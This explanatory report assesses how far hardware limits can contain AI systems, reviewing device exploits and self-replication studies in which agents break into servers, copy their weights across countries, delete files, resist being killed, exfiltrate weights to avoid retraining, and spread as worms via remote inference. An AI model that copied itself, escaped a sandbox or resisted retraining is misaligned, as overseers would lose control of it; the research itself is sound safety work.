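Checkoway, Feldman and colleagues (2009), in *Can DREs Provide Long-Lasting Security?*, tested the strict design on the Sequoia AVC Advantage, an American voting machine. They saw it as a best case for the defender because the machine only counts votes and has defences against injected code. Three 64-kilobyte ROM chips hold the software for its 8-bit processor. If the processor tries to fetch an instruction from writable memory, a circuit on the board interrupts it and the machine halts.

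The team had no source code, so they worked out the hardware and software by examining a machine from a government surplus sale, where a colleague had bought five for $82. They found a flaw in the way one of its programs reads a memory cartridge and used it to start a return-oriented program, which is assembled from fragments of code already in the ROM. A single 16-kilobyte section of the ROM supplied enough fragments for any computation, and they ran a sorting routine to demonstrate this. They then wrote a 3.2-kilobyte program that lets an election proceed normally, moves half of one candidate's votes to another after the polls close and adjusts the records to match. It worked on the real machine at the first attempt, without any change to the ROM.

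So a device can do new things even when nobody can change its program. But the attack requires someone to reach the machine the night before the election with a prepared cartridge, which an AI system on a network could do only with a person's help. The hostile program is also held in working memory, which a real shutdown would have cleared. Checkoway and colleagues therefore had to make the machine imitate a shutdown overnight to keep control of it. A great advantage of a strict ROM device is that cutting the power removes the hostile program.

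"Can DREs Provide Long-Lasting Security?" estimates that its attack on a voting machine took less than 16 person-months and would cost about $100,000 to repeat. That figure is for expert human labour in 2009, and automating the work would lower it. The attack used return-oriented programming, which appeared about two decades after the machine was designed, and voting machines stay in service for twenty or thirty years. A device with a fixed program can be safe against every technique known when it goes on sale and still be compromised later, and its owner cannot patch it.

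Accessories can also weaken a strict design. CRN's *E-Voting Machines Easily Hacked* covers a separate study of the same model, which found that an intruder could alter votes by swapping a ROM chip or the processor. That study also warned that fraudulent firmware could spread between machines on the cartridges for audio ballots. Later versions of the machine have an extra circuit board for audio voting, so a feature for blind voters appears to have added a way for such firmware to spread that the original lacked.

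Francillon and Castelluccia attacked a device with the modified Harvard design, the Micaz wireless sensor, which has an 8 MHz chip, 128 kilobytes of program memory and 4 kilobytes of working memory. Many researchers believed that nobody could inject code into such a node, partly because its memories are separate and each radio message carries at most 28 bytes. By sending many small messages and reusing fragments of the bootloader, they got the node to write foreign code into its own program memory, where it survived a reset. They also wrote a worm of about one kilobyte that can copy itself to neighbouring nodes. Whoever controls such a network can listen in on its readings, change its settings or use it as a botnet, a group of captured machines that act on one person's orders.

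The experiment favoured the attacker in several ways. The researchers added the flaw to a sample program themselves, although developers had recently found and fixed similar flaws in the sensors' operating system. They also assumed that all nodes run identical code and that the attacker knows it exactly. They left the worm's behaviour in a large network for later work. But the first stage of the attack turned out to need little code. The researchers found usable fragments in nine of the ten programs they searched, including a program of only 2.2 kilobytes. The exception was Null, a 0.6-kilobyte program.

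Rewritable firmware thus lets an intruder stay permanently, whereas the voting machine recovers when it loses power. Manufacturers accept this risk because they can't remotely repair firmware stored in ROM. A serious bug would make such sensors useless, and collecting thousands of them by hand is impractical.

### Weird machines

Security researchers have a general theory of such attacks, based on the idea of a "weird machine". According to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, the term first referred to finding a machine hidden inside the target and programming it through carefully chosen inputs. The inputs are the program, and the target's own mechanisms serve as the instruction set.

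Beer and Groß (2022), of Google's Project Zero security team, describe a real attack on iPhones that the research group Citizen Lab attributed to the spyware company NSO. It arrived as a message attachment and exploited a flaw in a decoder for JBIG2, an image compression format. JBIG2 has no way to express a program, but the flaw let the image's drawing commands perform logical operations on other parts of the phone's memory. SecurityWeek quotes the team's finding that the attackers used more than 70,000 commands to build a small computer inside the decoder, with registers and a 64-bit adder. That computer then loaded the next stage of the attack.

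Even circuits without a program can behave this way. A direct memory access (DMA) engine is hardware that copies data into and out of main memory so that the processor can do other work. In *Run-DMA*, Rushanan and Checkoway prove that chains of such copies are enough for any computation. Roughly, if one copy can overwrite the address that the next copy reads from, a copy can look up an answer in a table, and enough lookups can be combined into a calculation. They also used copies alone to build malware that gave chosen programs higher privileges on the computer, according to UC San Diego's *Pinpointing a Security Vulnerability in How Computers Use Memory*. *The Page-Fault Weird Machine* shows that a PC processor's built-in reaction to memory errors can perform general computation without the processor executing a single instruction.

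In both cases the fixed circuit reads its commands from writable memory, so a sequence of commands can serve as a program. An intruder can't program a plain adder this way because it reads no commands from memory. When a manufacturer describes a chip as fixed-function, it is therefore worth asking where its list of tasks is stored and who can write to it.

Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, put these ideas on a formal footing in 2017. He starts from the machine that the developer meant to build, which he treats as a finite-state machine: a set of states, with rules for which input leads from one state to another. The actual software is an attempt to imitate that machine on a general processor. Every state the processor can be in then belongs to exactly one of three groups:

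all processor states = sane states + transitory states + weird states

Sane states correspond to states of the intended machine. Transitory states occur between sane states and always lead to the next one, whatever the next input. All other states are weird. They have no meaning in the design, but a programming error, a hardware fault or a mistake in copying the program can put the processor into one.

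When a processor enters a weird state, one its software's rules were not written for, the software keeps applying those rules, and each new input triggers another step. The resulting computer is called a weird machine. Exploiting it takes three things: choosing a suitable sane state to start from, moving the processor from there into a weird state, and then sending inputs that break one of the intended machine's security rules.

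Neither attackers nor defenders know in advance what a given weird machine can do, because nobody designed it. Dullien thinks that complexity favours attackers and that, with enough time to prepare, they can exploit most programs. Communications of the ACM describes a similar shift among researchers, who used to explain an exploit by one programmer's mistake and now explain it by a property of the target as a whole.

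Yet Dullien also proves that some simple programs are safe against a strong attacker. His example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, each a 32-bit number, and releases a secret only in exchange for its password. An attacker should do no better than guessing:

chance of obtaining the secret ≤ number of attempts ÷ 2³²

He then gives the attacker the unrealistic power to stop the program at any moment, flip any one bit of memory outside the seven cells that serve as registers, and let the program continue.

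Dullien writes the server in two ways. One version keeps its pairs in linked lists, where each entry contains the address of the next. If an attacker flips a single bit in an address, the program reads the list from the wrong position and mistakes other numbers for passwords. The attacker can then extract the secret with a few more messages. The other version keeps the pairs in a plain table and searches it from top to bottom. A flipped bit in this version can only alter a stored password or secret, and Dullien shows that an attacker who can't flip bits could get the same result with at most 10,000 extra messages. With 4.3 billion possible passwords, 10,000 extra guesses have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of success.

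Using linked lists made one version vulnerable. A defence that checks only the order in which instructions run would not have protected it, because the attacker does not change that order in either version.

This result is encouraging for single-purpose hardware, since a sensor's software can be about as simple as Dullien's server. But it covers only one flipped bit and one security rule. The flaw in the voting machine let an attacker change roughly a dozen bytes, which is much more powerful than flipping one bit. Dullien also considers proofs of this kind extremely difficult for complex systems. Manufacturers could still keep single-purpose programs short enough to analyse completely and prefer plain tables where speed permits.

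### Peripherals and industrial controllers

A disk drive or network card is a single-purpose device inside a general-purpose computer, with its own small processor and firmware. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky reported that a group of attackers it named Equation had tools for rewriting the firmware of hard disks from more than a dozen brands. Code in the firmware survives when the owner erases the disk and reinstalls the operating system.

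A peripheral can also do far more harm than its small processor would suggest. *Thunderclap*, by Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, points out that peripherals with direct memory access can read and write all of a computer's memory. An attacker may need only seconds of physical access to plug one into a modern Thunderbolt port. Computers can restrict each peripheral to certain regions of memory with a unit called an IOMMU, and *Thunderclap* investigates weaknesses in how operating systems use it. A weak chip inside a powerful computer can therefore be a way into that computer, so a network owner should assess the two together.

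The best-known malware for industrial controllers is Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010. It spread among Windows computers, and when it found a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers, it changed the programs they used to drive centrifuges. The target was almost certainly Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The operators saw normal readings while the centrifuges ran at damaging speeds. Stuxnet reached the controllers through the same engineering software that technicians use to program them. Industrial controllers are designed to be reprogrammed because factories need to adjust them, and their safety depends largely on the office computers that can write to them.

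### What a captured device still lacks

These attacks changed what each device did, but not its capacity. The Micaz still has 128 kilobytes of program memory, and the voting machine had roughly 10 kilobytes left after the vote-shifting program was installed.

Small devices can therefore carry hostile code but no capable model. Their lack of memory is a much more dependable barrier than their specialisation, because it holds even when the software has flaws. However, limited memory does little to reduce the damage from hostile code, since a few kilobytes are enough to change an election result. The limit also depends on the memory of the whole machine, not just the part under attack. In the iPhone case, the image decoder had one narrow job, but the computer that the attackers built inside it could work on the phone's memory.

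Specialisation can even make a chip better at running AI. GPUs were first built to draw graphics, which requires much the same arithmetic as neural networks. NPUs are more specialised still and do little apart from that arithmetic. Both are special-purpose chips in the ordinary sense, and they are among the best hardware for running an AI model.

AI accelerators also appear in products with one apparent job, such as security cameras that recognise faces. An intruder who controls such a camera does not need a weird machine, because the chip already runs neural networks and the intruder can usually replace the file that contains the network. Only a chip with one model's weights built into its circuits would prevent this. Without such a chip, a camera with an accelerator and 8 gigabytes of memory should count as a small general-purpose computer, whatever it is sold for.

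## What have experiments shown about AI systems copying themselves to new machines?

A hacked thermostat can carry hostile code but not a capable model, so researchers who study self-replication have given their AI systems more powerful machines to copy themselves to. The earliest experiments tested each step of copying separately. Later ones combined the steps but gave the AI a login to the new machine, and in a May 2026 study the AI had to break in first. None of these studies varied the new machine's GPU to find out when copying fails, which is the evidence most needed to assess the hardware argument.

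### The steps one at a time

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes the first tests, in which researchers asked agents to install a model other than their own. In 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had agents set up GPT-J, an older open-weight model, on a rented cloud server. Google DeepMind asked its Gemini models to install Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, and, in a separate task, a web-browsing agent. OpenAI asked its o1 model to run Mistral 7B in a container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer.

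The models mostly failed the self-replication tests. Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication* collects the developers' own results, including DeepMind's finding that neither of the two Gemini models it tested could complete any task. OpenAI found that o1 left major parts of the work undone and in several runs installed an easier model than the one requested. That shortcut counted as a failure, but it matters for containment because an AI system that doesn't fit on a machine might install a smaller model there instead.

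In 2025 Black and colleagues published RepliBench, a larger set of tests. According to Air and colleagues, it divides replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting them up on a new computer and staying there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. RepliBench scores each task separately, so a high score doesn't show that one agent can do them all in a row. A long job produces a lot of text, and an agent that can do every step may still run out of room for that text before it finishes.

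### Copying with a login supplied

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai then tested the whole process. Its first paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), tested two open-weight models of about 70 billion parameters. To count as a success, the copy had to work like the original and keep running independently of it. Meta's Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen in nine of ten, according to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?*.

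The 2025 paper by Pan and colleagues extended the test to 32 models, with ten trials each. The experimenters told the agent to replicate itself and gave it a passkey for a service that assigned it a new container. The agent had to log in, transfer its weights and harness, install the necessary software, and start the model and the harness. The experimenters deliberately left some packages off the list of required software, so the agent had to notice they were missing. A trial succeeded if the model and the harness were both running on the new machine and answered a greeting. The agent had 40 minutes or two hours, depending on the model's size.

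Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. Qwen2.5-32B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large each succeeded in seven of ten trials. The smallest to succeed was Qwen2.5-14B, although the paper gives its success rate as 30 per cent in one place and 10 per cent in another. Every model that scored below about 39 on LiveBench, a general test of ability, failed. Small models therefore failed mainly because they weren't capable enough, and newer small models are more capable.

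Pan and colleagues had the AI system copy itself between two containers on the same server. The new container had an A800, a data-centre card with 80 GB of memory, along with the server's ordinary processors and a terabyte of working memory. Even Mistral Large, which would take 246 GB at 16 bits per weight, could fit on that card once compressed. The commands from one successful trial show a version that people had already compressed with GPTQ, which takes about 62 GB at 4 bits, so the agent didn't have to work out how to shrink the model itself. Pan and colleagues also point out that a 14-billion-parameter model can run on a mid-range PC. This is plausible, since such a model takes 7.4 GB at 4 bits per weight, but the experiment didn't test copying to a PC.

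The group came closest to limiting the hardware in three tests with obstacles on the target machine. One target lacked essential software, another had programs occupying its network ports, and a third had too little free disk space. The agent, running on Qwen2.5-72B, installed the software, shut down the programs and deleted existing files. An owner who relies on a full disk to keep a model out could therefore lose both the protection and the files. None of the three tests changed the GPU.

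The forum post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* gives a mixed response to the claim that a "red line" has been crossed. It accepts that the 2024 paper shows agents copying themselves to other file systems, and that the group succeeded where OpenAI had failed. But it argues for a broader inquiry into which kinds of replication count as red lines, which systems can manage them, and how much the harness contributes. The harness's contribution is hard to judge from the group's own accounts, because the 2025 paper calls its harness generic, with no special design for dangerous abilities, while Fudan University's project page describes one optimised to bring out as much of the model's ability as possible.

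### Adding the break-in

Experiments that supply a login leave out the hardest part of spreading to a stranger's computer, which is breaking in. A study that Air and colleagues published through Palisade Research in May 2026 included that step. In the main experiments, each run started two containers on a GPU server. One held the agent, and the other ran a web application with a single security flaw of a common type. The prompt gave the agent the target's location and instructions to take control of the machine and set up a working copy of the model there, but it did not identify the flaw. Nobody helped the agent once the run had begun.

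The team tracked eight milestones. The first four covered the break-in and were finding the application, obtaining login details, logging in and gaining full control of the machine. The other four covered the copying and were locating the model's files, transferring the weights, starting the model on the new machine and getting an answer from it. For the open-weight models, the first agent launched a second one to do the copying so that neither would fill its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once.

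The campaign included more than 1,000 runs with 22 versions of the prompt. The table gives results for the first target and leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Hardware it ran on | Runs without refusal | Took full control | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | one A100, 80 GB | 48 of 59 | 28 (58%) | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | two H100s, 80 GB each | 47 of 124 | 30 (64%) | 9 (19%) |
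| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | one A100, 80 GB | 31 of 31 | 25 (81%) | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | one A100, 80 GB | 25 of 26 | 9 (36%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | developer's servers | 36 of 40 | 35 (97%) | 29 (81%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | developer's servers | 37 of 43 | 37 (100%) | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | developer's servers | 36 of 36 | 36 (100%) | 2 (6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | developer's servers | 36 of 82 | 34 (94%) | 12 (33%) |
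| GPT-5.1 | developer's servers | 85 of 127 | 77 (91%) | 0 |
| GPT-5 | developer's servers | 47 of 50 | 45 (96%) | 0 |

The Claude and GPT models installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rather than their own, which they can't access. Opus 4.6's 81 per cent therefore measures its skill at breaking in and installing a model. It doesn't show that Opus 4.6 could run on hardware other than what its developer provides. Outside the laboratory, the same actions would have left behind an agent considerably weaker than Opus 4.6.

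The comparison at the top of the table can't show how hardware affects the results. A model on one A100 did better than a model more than four times its size on two H100s, but each open-weight model ran on only one set of hardware, and the larger one used a different harness. The samples are also small. The standard 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from about 22 to 47 per cent for the smaller model and from about 10 to 33 per cent for the larger one.

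The two models with 35 billion parameters allow a cleaner comparison, because they need the same memory and ran on the same card. The newer one was clearly better at hacking, taking control of the target in 81 per cent of runs against 36 per cent for the older one. It also made four working copies while the older one made none, but that difference is less certain. If the two models were equally good, the older one would still have made none of the four about 9 per cent of the time by chance. Hacking ability improved with no change in hardware, so a machine that could host only a mediocre attacker one year may be able to host a good one the next.

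### Hacking failures and installation failures

Most of the failures among the six Claude and GPT models came after the model had taken control of the target machine. These models went ahead without refusing in 277 runs, and 228 of those runs produced no working copy. The model failed to take control of the target in 13 of the 228, and in the other 215 it took control but couldn't get the copy working. The open-weight models failed 59 times before gaining control and 63 times after.

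Different models failed at different steps. GPT-5.1 located the model files in 78 runs but transferred the weights in only 22, and it started the model once, without getting an answer from it. Opus 4.5 started the model 26 times and got an answer 6 times. Qwen3.6-27B almost always transferred its weights once it had control, but then failed to start the model in 11 of 27 runs. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B never launched the second agent properly in half of the runs where it took control, but every run in which it transferred the weights ended with a working copy.

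Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to full context windows and transfers that took too long, not to a lack of ability. Neither cause has much to do with the target's hardware, which was good enough in every case. The 122-billion-parameter model's files came to about 119 GB, or roughly one byte per weight. Transferring them takes 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit a second and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. A slow network can therefore make an attempt run out of time, but only if there is a time limit, as there was in these experiments.

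After one of these failures, an agent can try again. If each attempt has a one in three chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts produce at least one copy 87 per cent of the time. Retrying does not help if the machine has too little memory for the model. Low success rates in these experiments are therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a shortage of memory would be.

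### A chain across four countries

A worm's copies must be able to copy themselves. Air and colleagues first tested this by saving a target's state after a successful run, then starting a new run from that state against a target with a different flaw. Again excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 10 of 114 runs at the second step and 6 of 94 at the third. Multiplying the rates for all three steps gives about one complete chain per thousand single attempts, but each agent had only one try at one target.

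The team also ran a chain of copies on rented machines, without containers. It started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a server in Canada. The agent broke into a server in the United States, copied its own weights, harness and instructions there, and started the copy. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next one to a server in India. Each target had a different security flaw and different login details, and the original instructions contained nothing specific about the later targets. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The team stopped the experiment there, with the last copy working.

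This single completed chain shows that such a thing can happen, but not how often. The experimenters had also set up each server so that the same name pointed to the next target, which meant the agents did not have to search for targets.

How far a real outbreak would go depends on how many new copies each copy makes on average:

new copies per copy ≈ suitable machines it can reach × chance of success on each

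If the result is above one, the number of copies grows; below one, the outbreak tends to die out. At the one-in-three rate of Qwen3.6-27B, a copy that can reach four suitable machines makes 1.3 new ones on average, and a copy that can reach two makes 0.7. At a success rate of 6 per cent it would need 17 machines. Better models and repeated attempts raise the second factor. Hardware limits act on the first, and they set a ceiling that skill doesn't affect. If only two other computers on a closed network can hold the model, it can make at most two full copies there, however good it is at hacking. (One copy may of course be enough to do serious harm.)

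### What the machines had in common

Three of the four servers in the chain had an A100 and the fourth had an H100, each with 80 GB of memory, which made them all more than adequate for a 27-billion-parameter model. The study shows that copying works on adequate hardware, but it doesn't test whether weak hardware stops it, because no agent had to deal with a machine that was too small.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that a target needs enough GPU memory and disk space for the model, and that only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. They say the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable servers that are both reachable and easy to break into. This supports the hardware argument, and it comes from people who are trying to warn about the risk. They expect the obstacle to shrink as capable models get smaller and GPUs become more common.

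Their conclusion that Qwen3.6-27B runs on consumer-grade hardware goes further than the experiment. It rests on a rule of thumb from the research organisation Epoch AI that the best gaming cards can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters. A 4-bit version of the model would fit in a gaming card's memory. But the test runs used an 80 GB card, and compressing the model reduces its quality somewhat, which could matter in a task where it already fails two times out of three. A gaming PC would probably work as a host, with a lower success rate, but this still needs to be measured.

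A simple, direct test would keep the model and the security flaw fixed and reduce the target's GPU memory step by step, down to a machine with no GPU. A capable agent might compress its weights, run them slowly from disk, split them across several machines, or install a smaller model, as o1 did when it found Mistral 7B too difficult. It might also install only its harness on the target and keep using a model elsewhere, as the worm built by Guan and colleagues does on weak machines. Installing a smaller model or only the harness would not count as self-replication in the strict sense, but the other three would.

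### Easy targets and explicit instructions

There are two obvious objections to the Palisade study. The targets were easy, and the agents did what the prompt told them to do.

The first objection is largely right. Each application had one simple flaw and none of the firewalls, rate limits or intrusion detection that a company would normally use. Each also stored the underlying server's login details where an intruder could read them, which real applications rarely do. Air and colleagues concede all this, but reply that hacking ability is improving independently and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. They cite an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped from a sandbox, although it copied no weights. The reply is reasonable, but the rates for gaining control of the target still shouldn't be carried over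 to well-defended networks. The rates for installing a model on a machine already under control are more informative, because installing a model on an ordinary server wouldn't be much harder than installing one on the test servers.

They also argue that defenders would struggle to keep up. Monitoring could pick up signs of a copying agent, such as a huge file transfer and a busy GPU. But the agents used several transfer methods, and some downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, though the experimenters had not suggested it. Blocking large transfers between a company's own machines would not have stopped those downloads. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and the study cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Copying is harder to spot in a data centre, where large model downloads happen every day, than on a factory network, where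 a 50 GB transfer to a control computer should look very odd.

The objection about instructions doesn't apply to deliberate misuse, because a criminal who releases a worm will instruct it to spread. It is relevant to the fear that an AI system might copy itself on its own initiative, for which there is a different kind of evidence.

### Ability and tendency

An AI system's ability to replicate is whether it succeeds when it tries, and its propensity to replicate is whether it tries without being told to. Results on one are only weak evidence about the other. Opus 4.6 made working copies in most runs after a direct order, but this doesn't show whether it would try to copy itself when given an ordinary office task.

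Researchers test whether agents tend to copy themselves by giving them another job in which copying themselves would be useful. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes two such scenarios: in one, the agent has to keep a service running smoothly as demand rises and falls, and in the other, an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of the service to save resources. According to a summary by Air and colleagues, a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate under this kind of operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines.

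It is unclear how worrying this is. Good system administrators start another copy of a service when demand rises, and cloud software does it automatically. The behaviour becomes dangerous when the agent exceeds a limit someone has set or hides the new copies.

Pan and colleagues report that an agent read a file announcing that an upgrade would permanently shut it down, then copied itself to another machine although nobody had told it to replicate. The file gave the risk of self-replication as the reason for the shutdown, which may have suggested the idea. The agent had also been told to analyse the file while trying to keep the system running and preserve ongoing processes during the upgrade, and copying itself to a second machine is a fairly literal way to do that. In a further test, the agent set up a background program that restarted it whenever somebody killed it, but the prompt had told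 it to keep itself from being killed. The first case shows that vague instructions about continuity can lead to replication, but neither case is good evidence of a drive to survive.

Air and colleagues also describe stronger evidence from a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given an opportunity, the model took steps to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. This behaviour also needed a specially built situation. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although models' success rate on its replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

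AI systems' ability to copy themselves has grown quickly, but their tendency to do so appears mostly when experimenters arrange for it. That tendency could grow as developers train agents for longer tasks, because an agent that gets switched off can't finish its work. The leading companies have meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but had removed it from the relevant thresholds by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a model's release.

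### How much computing power could rogue copies obtain?

Rogue copies could spread beyond hacked machines, since anyone with money can rent a GPU. In 2024 METR published an analysis of what it calls rogue replication, in which AI agents that nobody controls earn money, acquire computing power and avoid being shut down. As Longterm Wiki summarises it, METR found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. Even weak agents might earn a lot through crime, since 5 per cent of the market in business email fraud, where criminals pose as a colleague or supplier, would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR also thought the agents could obtain GPUs without legal standing and hide them in enough separate places to make a complete shutdown impractical.

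In the Palisade study, renting an A100 costs one to two dollars an hour. At two dollars, every 100 million dollars a year would keep about 5,700 of them running around the clock, each with room for a model like Qwen3.6-27B. This assumes the agents could spend the money without cloud companies noticing, which is disputed. Some people think blocking payments for computing power would be fairly easy. Others reply that it would mean policing every rental of an ordinary eight-GPU server, which would be hard.

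Hardware does more to limit the spread of the most capable systems than of weaker ones, at least until somebody shrinks the larger models. A future leading model might take up 5 terabytes even at 4 bits per weight, and would then need at least 63 well-connected cards with 80 GB of memory each. Rogue agents would find it far easier to rent single cards for small models than to assemble that many without attracting attention.

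METR has since evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and called it a low-risk incremental improvement. It repeated an earlier finding that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to rogue replication. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text of the evaluation. METR's judgement is consistent with the Palisade results, in which neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.1 produced a working copy. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, produced a working copy in a third of the runs it didn't refuse.

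## Can an AI system use a machine that is too weak to run it?

With remote inference, an AI system can use a machine far too weak to hold its model, as long as that machine can exchange text with a stronger one that runs the model. In the copying experiments, every new machine had a data-centre GPU because each copy had to run its own model. With remote inference, one capable machine can serve many weak ones, even from another building or country.

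### Reasoning on one machine and acting on another

The messages that pass between a harness and its model are small. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so an input of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes. A connection of one megabit a second carries that in a third of a second, but would need five days to carry the 54 GB of weights of a 27-billion-parameter model. An owner who slows a network to prevent large transfers therefore makes self-replication much harder but barely affects remote inference. Network delay also affects remote inference less than it affects a model split across many machines, because the split model sends data between machines for every token, while remote inference needs one exchange per step.

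There are two ways to divide the work. The harness can run on the weak machine, which then needs an operating system and room for an ordinary program and its software libraries. If that harness loses contact with one model, it can look for another. Alternatively, the harness can stay with the model while the weak machine runs only a small client, a program that fetches commands, executes them and returns the output. A client can be just a few kilobytes, but it is useless once nobody sends it commands.

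Criminals have used small devices as clients for decades. In 2016, Mirai, the best-known botnet of such devices, captured hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and home routers, mostly by trying factory-set passwords. Its operators used them to flood websites with traffic, and one attack made Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many people for several hours. Restarting a device cleared Mirai from its memory, but the device could be reinfected within minutes if its password stayed the same. The devices' lack of computing power hardly mattered because they only had to send traffic on command. But the operators could give them only simple orders, because no person could direct that many devices individually. An AI model could work out separate instructions for each device, as far as the hardware running the model allowed.

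### A worm for networks with few GPUs

The worm that Guan and colleagues built puts its harness on the weak machines. The researchers tested it on a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines, which are software imitations of separate computers. Five represented machines with GPUs, and the other 28 had none. Each of the 15 runs began with one agent on one captured machine and continued for seven days without human help. The agent started with no information about the network's layout or its flaws.

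The model, an open-weight release from 2025, was quantised to fit on a single card with 80 GB of memory. Evaluators had previously judged models of this size too weak to be a serious threat. Guan and colleagues attribute their different result to the harness, which splits an attack into eight phases and gives the model only the notes and tools for the current one. Within each phase, the harness calls the model separately to propose a plan, check it against past failures, choose an action, summarise the result and assess the attack's progress. The harness also looks up published information about security flaws, so the model doesn't have to know it already. On three hosts with flaws that became public only after the model's training, the agents gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

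This matters for hardware limits because the harness runs on an ordinary processor. With a better harness, an attack needs only a smaller model, which can run on a cheaper GPU.

On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took full control of 23.1 of the 33 hosts and started a copy of itself on 20.4. The copies made further copies, usually for about five generations and at most for seven. The paper gives the takeover rate as 73.8 per cent of the network, but that figure is the number of hosts taken over divided by the number of flaws identified. The worm took over 70 per cent of all hosts.

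Single attempts often failed. Guan and colleagues report a 44 per cent success rate, but their host-by-host counts add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34 per cent. The worm made up for this by attacking the same host again from other machines, and it compromised the most resistant host once in 54 attempts. Each target required hundreds of calls to the model, so the worm took about five days to reach half the network, which is slow for a worm.

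A "copy" in these results means a copy of the harness, so it doesn't meet the strict definition of self-replication. In the main runs, none of the 33 hosts ran a model, not even the five that represented GPU machines. The team had only 30 GPUs for 15 simulated networks, so it kept them in a shared pool outside the networks. Each infected host sent its requests back through the chain of hosts that led to its infection, and the first machine in the chain contacted the pool. The main runs therefore tested only remote inference, but they also show that captured machines can relay requests for one another.

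In the experiment, isolating the first machine would have cut every copy off from the model. The full design is meant to avoid this weakness by having the worm switch to another GPU host when it loses one. Guan and colleagues say that disabling any subset of the infected hosts would not neutralise the worm, but that can't be true if the subset includes every machine that runs the model and the remaining copies can't reach another one. Those copies would have no way to work out their next step.

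The test network was also unusually easy to attack. Every host had at least one flaw, every host could reach every other, and no active defence was running. The researchers set it up this way because they wanted to study how well the agent reasons about individual targets, not how well it finds rare ones or hides. In their summary of the work, Guan and colleagues call the network a worst case and say that even basic segmentation, which divides a network into zones and restricts traffic between them, would have substantially limited the worm's reach. The results are good evidence that a host without a GPU can carry the worm, but they are little help in estimating how much of a well-defended company's network it would capture.

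### How weak the weak hosts were

Four of the hosts represented small connected devices: a printer, a camera, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor. They were easier to take over than the other hosts. By the paper's counts, agents succeeded in 50 of 91 attempts on these devices, compared with 287 of 905 on the rest. The devices had simple flaws, such as a default password or a missing permission check.

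However, each of the four was a virtual machine running Alpine Linux, a compact version of Linux. The paper doesn't give their memory or processor speed, and a virtual machine on a laboratory server can have far more of both than a real camera. The worm also had to install supporting software on each host, and it ran into errors on the more minimal systems.

The result should also hold for devices that are small Linux computers, such as many routers and cameras, if they have enough memory and storage for the harness. No one has measured how much they need. The result doesn't hold for a microcontroller without an operating system, because this kind of harness needs one to run. An intruder could still install a small client there, like the one-kilobyte worm that Francillon and Castelluccia wrote for wireless sensors, but would have to write it for that particular chip. Guan and colleagues claim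 that their design extends the attack surface to any networked device, but a test on four Linux machines isn't enough to show that.

### Finding a machine that can run the model

A worm in a network without GPUs depends on a model running outside the network until it captures a machine that can run one. In a separate test, Guan and colleagues attached real GPUs to the five hosts to see whether their worm could set up its own model. They gave the agent administrator credentials for each host, so the test did not cover breaking in. In 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 per cent), the agent got a model running on the new machine and started a copy of the worm that used that model.

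The paper also reports a success rate of 93.8 per cent for the same 32 attempts. This rate counts all 30 attempts in which a copy of the worm started, whether or not the copy had its own model, so it is not the rate of self-replication. In eight of the 30, the agent failed to set up a model on adequate hardware and started a copy that used the shared pool instead. Remote inference can therefore make up for a failed installation as well as a weak machine.

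Guan and colleagues estimate the number of suitable GPUs from Nvidia's revenue. The company's data-centre business took in about $472 billion over four financial years, and a card costs roughly $25,000 to $40,000. They conclude that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in that time, most of them with at least 80 GB of memory. Dividing the revenue by the price gives 12 to 19 million, and the true figure may be lower because part of the revenue came from networking equipment. The estimate also leaves out gaming cards, which can hold smaller models. An outbreak depends on how many of these GPUs are poorly protected and within reach, which the estimate doesn't measure.

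GPUs also limit how fast a worm can work. With the model loaded, an A100 in this study could handle about three requests at once, and a newer workstation card could handle about six. Each run had capacity for about ten simultaneous requests on average. Capturing more cameras gives the worm more places to act from but doesn't increase the number of requests the model can answer.

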